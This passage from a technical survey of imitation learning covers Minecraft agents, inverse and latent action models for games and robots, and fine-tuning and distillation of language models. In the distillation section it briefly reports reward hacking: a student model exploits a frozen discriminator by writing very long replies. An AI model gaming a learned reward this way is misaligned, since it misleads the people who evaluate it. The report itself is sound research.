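| Same, without the penalty described below | Lower | Crafting table |

The random policy failed because it almost never earned a reward to learn from. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. Later rewards could also mislead a learner. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get stone is to dig straight down, but this leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make the next pickaxe.

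These problems can be overcome. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer, a reinforcement learning program that also learns to predict the game, found diamonds from scratch without human data. The failure of the random policy is therefore evidence about the method and controls Baker and colleagues used, not about reinforcement learning in general.

The best policy made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. The policy found diamonds at least as often as people did, but it went on to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks, far less often. Training took about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 27 years of play. Each result comes from a single training run.

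### Keeping skills that do not pay yet

The videos include players smelting iron, so the cloned policy may have partly learned how to do it. But reinforcement learning first rewards the policy for chopping wood, and each update changes parameters that other skills also use. By the time the policy has ore and a furnace, it may have lost the ability to smelt, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

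To prevent it, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the cloned policy $\pi_0$:

$$\rho \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the cloned policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the learner changes these to 0.95 and 0.05, the sum is only 0.02. If it changes them to 0.999 and 0.001, the sum is 0.37. The penalty is therefore small for adjusting how often the learner takes an action, but large for giving one up.

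The penalty also changes how the learner explores. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for randomness, as GAIL's objective does, so that the learner tries every action when it has no evidence that one is best. In Minecraft, random key presses rarely produce the next item. With the penalty, a learner without such evidence acts as a person might, which is much more likely to produce it.

The weight $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending near 0.03. By then the rewards could outweigh the habits learned from the videos. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, and the policy obtained only the four items it could already get before reinforcement learning: logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

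### Reading the controls off the screen

VPT's inverse model works only for Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) trained a single inverse model on many PC games and found that it could also label video from games it had never trained on. The released version, open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*, was trained on 267 hours of play in 29 games.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) read players' actions from on-screen gamepads instead of inferring them from their consequences. Some players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such videos and trained a network to read the gamepad. To get training examples with known answers, they pasted gamepad pictures with random button states onto game footage. The network read buttons with 96% accuracy but was less precise with joysticks.

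They then kept only segments in which the player was acting at least half the time, because training on the full collection made the policy too passive, as in VPT. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also covered the gamepad picture before training, because the policy could otherwise have read the player's actions from it instead of learning to play, much like the car that relied on its brake light.

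The resulting policy, NitroGen, predicts 16 actions from a single frame. To test whether it helps with new games, Magne and colleagues left one game out of its training, then trained it further on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on that game. With 30 hours of data from a 3D action game, NitroGen's success rate was higher by a relative 52% on combat and 25% on navigation, but only 5% on tasks peculiar to that game. It can't plan ahead or follow instructions, and most of its training data comes from action games.

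### Practice inside a predicted game

The contractor recordings that OpenAI released from VPT were useful even without the online videos. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of them to train Dreamer 4, which never practices in the real game. Dreamer 4 first learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions. It then clones the contractors' play and improves the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for deviating from the cloned policy.

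Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of 60-minute episodes of the real game, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. The VPT policy trained on early-game videos, without reinforcement learning, made sticks 53% of the time and rarely got further. VPT with reinforcement learning found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4 and in less time, but only after 27 years of practice.

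Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found. VPT trained on about 70,000 hours, so the ratio is closer to 28. In their other comparisons, a modern network that simply cloned relevant parts of the contractor recordings also beat the VPT policy, whereas Baker and colleagues had found direct cloning much worse. The value of inferring labels for tens of thousands of hours of video therefore depends on the network and on how well researchers select the labelled data.

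Video without recorded actions can still help train the world model. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only 100 hours. By one standard measure of image accuracy, the model gained 85% as much from these actions as from the full set of actions, and by another it gained just as much. They did not test whether an agent trained inside this version of the model would play as well. Other methods learn their own codes for the actions and need no action labels at first.

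VPT also could not take instructions. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) addresses this with a model that learned from internet video to pursue goals it first receives during play. In *Lumine 2* (December 2026), Zou reported an agent that completes the main story of long commercial games using only the screen, keyboard and mouse. It finished Cyberpunk 2077's in 23.7 hours. The agent trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, much less than VPT or NitroGen used. According to Zou, its recurring failures now involve memory and learning during play more than basic control.

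AI agents have also finished Minecraft without learning from recorded play. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a Google language model the goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents controlled their players by writing code for an existing software library, so unlike VPT, they didn't have to learn to use the mouse and keyboard. They killed the dragon after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

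### Recordings of computer work

Like game videos, screen recordings of office software, programming and design don't include a record of the user's actions. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an inverse model to recover these actions from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. One part of the model finds when a click, scroll or other action happens, and another infers the click's position or the text typed. This produced 1.52 million steps. A small model trained on these steps and then on human demonstrations completed 15.8% of tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, compared with 9.3% for one trained without the videos. The higher figure seems to include some benefit from extra computation during the test.

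*Watch and Learn* (2025) infers each action from just two screenshots, one before it and one after. This works for a click that opens a menu, but copying text usually leaves the screen unchanged. The copy becomes evident only when the user pastes the text, perhaps minutes later. Copying is essential to the task, unlike pushing against a wall in a game, which also changes nothing on screen.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, an early 2026 system that deals with this by labelling long stretches of video together. Its inverse model first fills in the actions it can predict with the most confidence, then uses them to help predict the harder ones. The company trained this model on 40,000 hours of contractor recordings, 20 times as much as VPT used, and applied it to label a collection of 11 million hours of video. It then trained FDM-1 on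 part of that collection to predict the next action. FDM-1 can process well over an hour of video at once, compared with about six seconds for VPT.

Standard Intelligence compared training on inferred actions with training on the contractors' recorded ones. The inferred actions worked better for hitting targets with the mouse and operating menus and buttons, where the much larger supply of video helped. Performance on typing and tasks involving words improved more slowly with inferred actions, which the company attributes to labelling errors. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that such errors tend to accumulate in unusual situations, where a learner most needs reliable examples.

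FDM-1 also learned to steer a real car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys, after training on less than an hour of driving data. At the start of that training, it already chose correctly between left, right and no key half the time, much more often than a version that had not learned from screen recordings. The company gives no results on standard tests such as OSWorld, so FDM-1 is hard to compare with other computer-use agents. Many of those agents learn from tasks with checkable results instead of video. For example, OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning a software company's contract work into training tasks.

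## Robot skills from video with inferred actions

The inverse models in VPT and FDM-1 learned from recordings that included the true key presses. Videos of people have no equivalent labels for a robot, because a person folding a towel sends no commands to a robot's motors. A *latent action model* instead learns its own labels from video alone. Each label, called a *latent action*, is a code for the change between one frame and the next. Training on a few robot recordings then maps these codes to motor commands. If this works, cheap video can replace some expensive teleoperation.

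### Watching first, finding the controls later

Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, compared the idea to watching a friend play a video game before picking up the controller. Suppose a game character always moves one step left or right. A network that predicts the next position with the smallest squared error will predict an average of the two. Their method, ILPO, makes several predictions, one for each code $z$, and corrects only the one closest to what happened:

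$$\min_z \lVert \Delta_t - G(s_t, z)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the true change and $G(s_t,z)$ is the predicted one. If the two predictions start at 0.2 and −0.1 and the character moves one step right, training adjusts only the first. Eventually one prediction is close to +1 and the other to −1.

The policy then learns how probable each code is in each state. If the expert goes right 90% of the time, the average change is 0.8, and only probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce that average. Finally, the learner presses buttons in the real game, checks which code's prediction came closest to the result, and so learns which button matches which code.

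On Cartpole and Acrobot, ILPO matched the expert after fewer than 100 steps of practice. On Mountain Car and the platform game CoinRun, it fell short of the expert, and in some CoinRun training runs it learned nothing. ILPO still beat Torabi and colleagues' method, which has to learn a whole inverse model through practice.

In ILPO, a prediction that is never the closest never improves, so training can end with only a few codes in use. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, found that ILPO failed when trained on more than one level of a game at a time.

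### Two networks and a bottleneck

Schmidt and Jiang's own method, LAPO, trains two networks together. The inverse model receives both frames and produces a code. The *forward model* receives only the first frame and the code, and has to predict the second frame:

$$z_t = f(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = g(o_t, z_t), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

Both networks also receive an earlier frame. With no limit on the code, the inverse model could copy the whole second frame into it, and the forward model could copy it out. LAPO therefore restricts the code to combinations of a limited set of values. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, far too many for such a code. Since the forward model already has the first frame, the code is best used to describe what changed, and in a predictable game the shortest description of that change is the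 player's action.

Later methods mostly follow LAPO's three stages:

1. **Learn the codes.** The two networks train on unlabelled video.
2. **Clone the codes.** The inverse model labels the video with codes, and a policy learns to predict each code from the current frame, without the next one.
3. **Map codes to commands.** A small network, the *decoder*, learns from a little labelled data which action each code stands for.

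Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on 16 video games, using about 8 million frames of play by expert programs. In most games, the codes formed clusters that matched the true actions, although training had used no action labels. With fewer than 256 labelled steps, the decoder matched a reinforcement learner that had trained for 4 million steps and reached only 44% of the expert's score. When LAPO's policy was also trained for 4 million steps with the true reward, it matched the expert on average and beat it in nine games.

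Additional labels eventually stopped helping the decoder, probably because the same code could mean different actions in different places. The codes were also messier in games that show only the player's immediate surroundings. When the player moves, new scenery appears that the forward model can't predict from the first frame, so the code has to include some of the scenery as well as the action. LAPO's policies still did well in these games, but ordinary video contains much more change unrelated to the action.

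### From games to robot arms

LAPA (latent action pretraining) applied the three stages to robots. Its policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that receives an image and a written instruction and produces an action. The network first learned to predict codes from videos of robots and people, with no recorded actions, and then trained on a small set of robot recordings that included actions.

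On real robot tasks, LAPA outperformed OpenVLA, a leading model at the time that was pretrained on recorded robot actions. It also clearly outperformed earlier methods that trained without action labels, especially when the robot or its surroundings differed from those in the videos. Pretraining therefore did not need action labels to be competitive. LAPA and OpenVLA also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that codes are better training targets than recorded actions.

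### Why the background gets into the code

A latent action model has no way of knowing which changes the robot caused. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, analyzed the problem by splitting the change between two frames into two parts:

$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon ,$$

where $q$ is the effect of the action and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, such as a shaking camera or someone walking past. The forward model is supposed to predict the whole of $o'$. It can't work out $\varepsilon$ from the first frame, so the only way to reduce that part of its error is for the code to contain information about $\varepsilon$. Lee and colleagues proved that in a simplified model with linear networks, every optimal solution includes some of this information.

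The code may record background movement instead of the action. Suppose the code can hold one number, the action changes the image with a variance of 1, and an independent background movement changes it with a variance of 4. Encoding the action leaves an average squared error of 4, while encoding the background movement leaves an error of 1. Training to minimize this error will therefore produce a code for the background movement.

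To test for the leak in LAPA's latent action model, Lee and colleagues paired videos of a robot arm with altered copies in which a simulated arm of a different type made the same movement. They gave the inverse model the first frame of an original video and the second frame of its altered copy. The forward model then made its prediction from the original first frame and the resulting code. If the code described only the movement, the output would show the original arm in its new position.

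The output instead resembled the swapped-in frame, with the other arm. It predicted the true next frame 7.3 decibels less accurately than in normal use, so the squared error was about five times as large. As a prediction of the swapped-in frame, it was only 1.9 decibels worse than the model's normal predictions for the altered videos. The forward model had never received an image of the second arm, so the arm's appearance must have come through the code. The test proves that the code can carry appearance, but it does not measure how much the code carries in ordinary use, where an arm never changes type between frames.

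### Keeping the background out

The simplest remedy is to add some true actions to the first stage and train the model so that its codes predict them. Another is to replace raw pixels with the output of an image network such as DINOv2, which responds more to objects than to changes in the background.

Pairs of recordings can also help if they show the same movement from two cameras or in two settings. The program uses the code from one recording to predict the next frame of the other. This favors a code that describes the arm's movement, since the shaking of the first camera doesn't help predict the second recording. The code would still include the movement of someone walking through both recordings, because both show it.

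Lee and colleagues tried these remedies on real robot video, training each model from scratch. In the first column of results, 1 means that the code predicts the arm's change of position no better than always guessing the average. The second shows how much closer the output of the swap test was to the wrong frame than to the right one:

| Training | Error in the arm's movement | Preference for the swapped-in frame |
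|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.42 | +0.7 dB |
| Action labels | 0.12 | −4.0 dB |
| DINOv2 features | 0.32 | −3.4 dB |
| Paired recordings | 0.36 | −3.2 dB |

All three remedies reversed the preference for the wrong frame. Labels reduced the error most, unsurprisingly, since they train the code to predict the quantity the test measures. A robot can't do much without controlling its arm's rotation and its gripper's opening, but no model predicted either one better than guessing the average would. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small scale of the training.

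Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, left the codes alone and changed what the forward model has to predict. An existing segmentation program, SAM 2.1, marks the robot's pixels after someone draws a box around the robot in the first frame. If $M$ is 1 on those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lVert M\rVert_1}\,\lVert M \odot (\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1})\rVert^2 ,$$

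where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\lVert M\rVert_1$ is the number of robot pixels. Errors in the background now cost nothing, so the code has no reason to describe it. The networks still receive the whole image, because the robot may be reaching for a cup outside the marked area.

The test tasks used four simulated bodies and a simulated robot arm, each with plain video and with distracting video playing in the background. For the bodies, the distracting version also moved the camera and changed colors. Scores are percentages of the expert's:

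| Method | Bodies, plain | Bodies, distracting | Arm, plain | Arm, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 24% | 8% | 85% | 64% |
| With 128,000 action labels | 61% | 57% | 73% | 78% |
| With optical flow | 7% | 9% | 72% | 58% |
| With exact masks | 51% | 38% | 83% | 84% |

On the arm, where only the background changed, masks removed all the damage. On the bodies they removed only part of it, probably because camera movement and color changes also affect the robot's own pixels. The score on the distracting body videos was 36% with SAM's masks instead of the simulator's exact ones. Masks also doubled LAPO's score on plain video of the bodies, so they do more than hide distractions.

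*Optical flow* is an estimate of how each part of an image moves between frames, and it requires no action labels. Fechner and colleagues found little benefit from training the codes to predict it. Lee and colleagues, using a different version of the method, found that doing so raised a normalized score on one simulated running task from 0.05 to 0.18, which is still poor but slightly better than the other remedies achieved.

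### When codes are sure to match actions

In *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, Lachapelle (2025) proved that, for video without distractions, a version of LAPO's training produces codes that identify actions consistently: an action always gets the same code, whatever the state, and no two actions share a code. A decoder then only has to learn which code means which action, which it can do from very few labels.

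The proof assumes unlimited video, perfect training, a limited number of distinct actions and at least as many codes as actions. It also needs four conditions:

- For each action, a small change in the current frame causes only a small change in the next.
- Different actions always have visibly different effects.
- The situations in which the expert takes a given action form one connected region, with no gaps.
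- For any two actions, there is some situation in which the expert might take either.

The third condition keeps codes from changing meaning between settings. If the videos show a robot in a kitchen and in an office, with nothing in between, code 1 could mean left in the kitchen and right in the office without increasing prediction error. The fourth condition rules out an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. With such an expert, the forward model could predict the next frame from the current one and ignore the code, so every action might get the same code. ILPO had a similar problem in practice and did worse when the demonstrator never varied its actions.

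Robot video breaks several of these assumptions. Motor commands are continuous, and pushing harder against a wall changes nothing in the picture. Most importantly, the proof requires the current frame and the action to determine the next frame, which rules out a background that moves unpredictably. The theorem helps explain why a small set of separate codes works well in games, but it does not guarantee that the codes will exclude background movement in real video.

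### Codes that a policy can use

The second stage can fail even when the action codes are accurate. The inverse model infers which way the arm went from the next frame, but the policy has to predict the code without that frame, when several movements may be plausible. A policy trained with squared error averages the codes for those movements, and the average may not produce a sensible movement.

*LAFP* (Lyu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) replaced this policy with one that starts from random numbers and moves them toward a plausible code in three steps, much as a diffusion policy generates actions. On the 16 games that Schmidt and Jiang used, with action labels for about 10% of the data, the new policy succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaging policy.

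Lyu and colleagues checked whether the policies' codes still had their original meaning by reusing a decoder trained only on the inverse model's codes. The new policy's success rate stayed the same, while the averaging policy's fell to 44.6%.

Errors can also build up over several steps. Most methods score a code by how well it explains a single change. *ReLAP* (2026) instead trains codes on sequences in which each prediction starts from the results of earlier ones, so the codes must stay useful after small errors.

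### How much robot data human video replaces

In *ELA*, Hsu and Stone (2026) measured the benefit of human video on a real robot arm. For each of five tasks, they collected 10 robot demonstrations with recorded actions and 40 videos of people demonstrating the task. Their method trains the codes, policy and decoder together, so that the codes are easy to predict from the current image and to turn into commands.

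Training everything at once can produce a code that never changes, because such a code is the easiest to predict. Hsu and Stone therefore alternate between updating the code networks and updating the policy, and train both to agree with the features of an existing image network. Without this agreement, success on a subset of tasks fell from 83% to 45%.

They compared the method with an ordinary diffusion policy that learned only from the ten robot demonstrations, and with a policy trained on codes from LAPA's published inverse model. Each result comes from 20 attempts:

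| Task | Robot demonstrations only | LAPA's codes | New method with human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put food on a plate | 60% | 55% | 95% |
| Move food from a cabinet to a plate | 55% | 25% | 80% |
| Stack bowls | 40% | 35% | 70% |
| Pour into a bowl | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| Open an oven | 35% | 5% | 30% |
| Average | 48% | 26% | 70% |

LAPA's inverse model was trained on more than a million recordings, yet using its codes gave worse results than ignoring the human videos. Two other large latent action models averaged 27% and 8%. This was a hard test for them because their codes are mainly meant for pretraining large policies, which are then trained further on true actions. Here the codes stayed fixed, and only a new policy and decoder were trained on top of them.

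Another method learned general image features from the same human and robot videos before training a diffusion policy, and it succeeded only 38% of the time. Having more images therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement over robot demonstrations alone.

Even with the 40 videos, the decoder still needed ten robot demonstrations per task. Hsu and Stone did not train the diffusion policy on 50 real robot demonstrations, so it is unclear how many robot demonstrations would have helped as much as the videos did. The videos showed people doing the same tasks, which made them much easier to learn from than miscellaneous internet footage. Generalist's far larger GEN-1 also needed some robot data for each task.

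Human video helped least on tasks that required precision. Opening the oven requires the hand to follow the arc of the door, and Hsu and Stone think the model can't infer such exact movements from ordinary videos of people. They excluded tasks that need very fine finger control from the experiment.

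## Language models trained on written demonstrations

A written text records every choice its author made, word by word, unlike a video of a person, which lacks the commands a robot needs. This makes behavior cloning easy to apply to language models, and developers call this use *supervised fine-tuning*. People or other programs write good replies to sample requests, and a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text learns to predict those replies.

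### Text as a sequence of actions

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, starting with the user's request. The action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The policy is the language model, and the expert is whoever wrote the reply. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the action is "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". In general,

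$$s' = [s, a],$$

which just means that the new token joins the end of the text. Fine-tuning then maximizes the same sum of $\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ as any other behavior cloning. The reward is missing here too, since nobody has a formula for how helpful a reply is.

Language models trained on written demonstrations are open to distribution shift like any other cloned policy, because their own output becomes their input. If a model makes an arithmetic error in the second line of a solution, every later line has to continue from that error, and a competent writer's demonstrations contain few examples of doing so. Language models do have some advantages over robots. A robot has to find out by trial what its motors do, but the effect of adding a token is known in advance, so a language model can practice without a body or a simulator, and a bad practice reply breaks nothing. A token can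 also match the expert's exactly, as the horizon-free guarantee for cloning requires.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example of how far written demonstrations go. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in three steps:

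1. The contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 cloned them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' own replies. A second network learned a reward from the rankings, with the same kind of loss that T-REX used for ranked game demonstrations. Nine ranked replies give 36 pairs to learn from.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the cloned model to raise this reward, with a penalty for departing from the cloned model, much as in VPT.

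The contractors preferred the final model's replies to the cloned model's 73% of the time. The final model was trained on rankings as well as demonstrations, and its training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 4.9 for cloning. So the comparison shows that adding rankings to demonstrations helps a lot, but not that rankings alone would do better than demonstrations alone. One likely reason rankings help is that a demonstration shows only a good reply, while a ranking also identifies which of the model's own replies are bad. Both steps took far less computation than the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used for GPT-3's original training.

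The cloned model's validation loss was also misleading. The model's error on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of its replies kept improving with more training, so Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes.

### Who writes the demonstrations

Developers now want demonstrations from specialists, which has raised the price. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Most such work pays less. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects job advertisements, found that typical rates for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These are advertised rates and don't show how many hours of work people get.

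*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, is about a writer who lost her content marketing work to AI. An advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour led her to Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced it was over. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and investors valued the company at $10 billion in 2025.

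The lists of criteria serve as reward functions, while the answers serve as demonstrations. A model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can test whether a piece of code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on having professionals write criteria for judging such work. Experts now sell both reward functions and demonstrations, even though demonstrations were originally used because rewards were hard to write.

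A dataset the size of InstructGPT's, with 13,000 demonstrations, would cost about $1.8 million at $45 an hour if each demonstration took three hours to write, and $15.6 million at $400 an hour. Having an existing model write the answers costs far less.

### Answers the learner has no basis for

An expert writer may know things that the model doesn't, which causes the same problem as when an expert driver reacts to a child the learner's camera can't see. Suppose a demonstration gives the correct location of a small town, but nothing in the model's earlier training connects the town to that location. The model can memorize this one answer, but it may also learn a more general habit of answering unfamiliar questions by confidently naming a plausible place.

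In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with a Google model, PaLM 2-S, and short factual questions. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 of the model's answers to each question. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, and as known otherwise. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on new questions.

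The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and learning them did harm. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u .$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of all training examples that the model now answers correctly, with $k$ counting known facts and $u$ counting unknown ones. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones should get about 40.6% of new questions right. Once it has learned the unknown facts too, that should fall to 36.4%.

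In the extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it did not already know. Accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Even on the type of question that the original model answered most reliably, accuracy fell from 96% to 56%, so training had made the model worse at producing facts it already knew. Stopping after five to ten passes avoided most of the damage, as did removing the unknown facts from the data.

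The experiment used one-line answers from a single model and counted wrong answers as a stand-in for invented ones. But the explanation has other support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models, given a question they couldn't answer, imitated the replies their training data gave to other such questions. If that is right, demonstrations that answer these questions with "I don't know" should teach a model to say so, but the writer first has to find out what the model knows.

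### Copying a stronger model

The same concern applies when a better language model writes the demonstrations. In early 2023, several open models trained on ChatGPT's output seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. To test this, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, collected up to 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online and fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses.

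Paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitator closely copied ChatGPT's style, including its authoritative tone. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the model before imitation training and 83% for a second attempt by ChatGPT. But on factual questions from the Natural Questions test, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% after imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The raters had apparently mistaken fluent, well-organized answers for correct ones. More imitation data did not improve results on any of the knowledge, coding or problem-solving tests, but a larger starting model did.

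Narrower imitation worked much better. The same model scored 27% after training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it already has. The later experiment with unknown facts is consistent with this. They left open whether a far larger and more varied set of examples could transfer general ability.

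Language models can learn to reason from written demonstrations, at least in mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report by an AI company, describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 prompts with a stronger model's written reasoning and answers. The trained model solved 60% of the problems in AIME'24, a demanding school mathematics competition. The report also cites two older models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that reached 55.5% and 69.7% after training on 800,000 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

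*Distillation*, the usual name for training a student model on a teacher model's output, can therefore transfer more than style. The later projects had better starting models and more data than Gudibande and colleagues had, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The written reasoning probably helped, because each step of a solution follows from the ones before it, and a student can learn to take such steps without memorizing new facts. Further improvement takes much more data, however. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that going from 60% to 70% by the same method would take about two million prompts, five times as many as reaching 60%.

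### Grading the student's own text

A student that trains only on the teacher's solutions gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* deals with this in the spirit of DAgger. The student writes a solution, and the teacher grades every token of it. For token $x_t$, the student's reward is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

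where $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is −3.9. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the reward is +0.47, and if the two agree, it is zero. The average reward is highest when the student behaves like the teacher in the states that the *student* reaches.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems bases the reward only on whether the final answer is right, so the reward doesn't show which of a thousand tokens went wrong. The teacher instead grades individual tokens. In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began each wrong line of thought. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed naturally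 from what the student had already written.

Grading also takes little compute. The teacher computes its probabilities for the student's text in a single pass through the network, without having to write anything itself. It can even grade unfinished solutions.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes a comparison by the team behind the Qwen3 models. Both methods started from a student that had already cloned a teacher's answers. GPQA-Diamond is a test of difficult science questions, and the cost is in hours of computation on one graphics processor:

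| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 hours |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 hours |

On-policy distillation was more accurate on both tests with a tenth of the computation. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the approach with its own student and raised the student's AIME'24 score from 60% to 70%, using between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation that it extrapolated cloning would need. Reinforcement learning, however, doesn't require a teacher that is already better than the student. A teacher with a better test score also may not be enough for distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, found that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher reasons in a way compatible with the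 student's and offers abilities that are new to the student.

### A discriminator for replies

Computing the teacher's grades requires its probabilities, but companies that sell access to their best models often provide only the text. *SODA* (2026) describes cloning that text as the dominant approach in this situation. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced the missing grades with a discriminator, which GAIL also uses when the expert can't be questioned. They call the method generative adversarial distillation, or GAD.

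The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole reply a single score. It learns to score the teacher's reply above the student's reply to the same prompt, using the ranking loss from T-REX and InstructGPT. This requires no human rankings, because the teacher's reply always counts as the better one. The student writes eight replies to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average scores more probable. The student and discriminator both keep training, as in GAIL.

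The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot users. GPT-4o graded the students on 500 other prompts, where the teacher scored 51.7:

| Student | Before training | Cloning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

On three other sets of prompts, cloning often did not improve the students or made them slightly worse, while GAD improved all of them. Human judges also preferred GAD's replies to the cloned students' in most comparisons. The cloned student shared more exact word sequences with the teacher but scored lower, which resembles the earlier finding about style.

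The largest student probably did not surpass GPT-5-Chat, although the table suggests it did. Its replies averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the cloned student, and Ye and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to reward the level of detail, among other qualities. They also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which version of each student to report.

Some of the lessons from simulated bodies also applied to language models. When the researchers trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing replies of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator had no training before the adversarial phase, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below plain cloning. Using a discriminator larger than the student did not help. Training the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 processors.

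### Learning to reason without a checker

GAD imitates the style and content of replies, but demonstrations by people usually leave out the reasoning behind them. A good answer on a technical forum, for instance, seldom includes the author's false starts. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the expert's answer and $z$ the unrecorded reasoning, then cloning would have to raise

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a, z \mid q),$$

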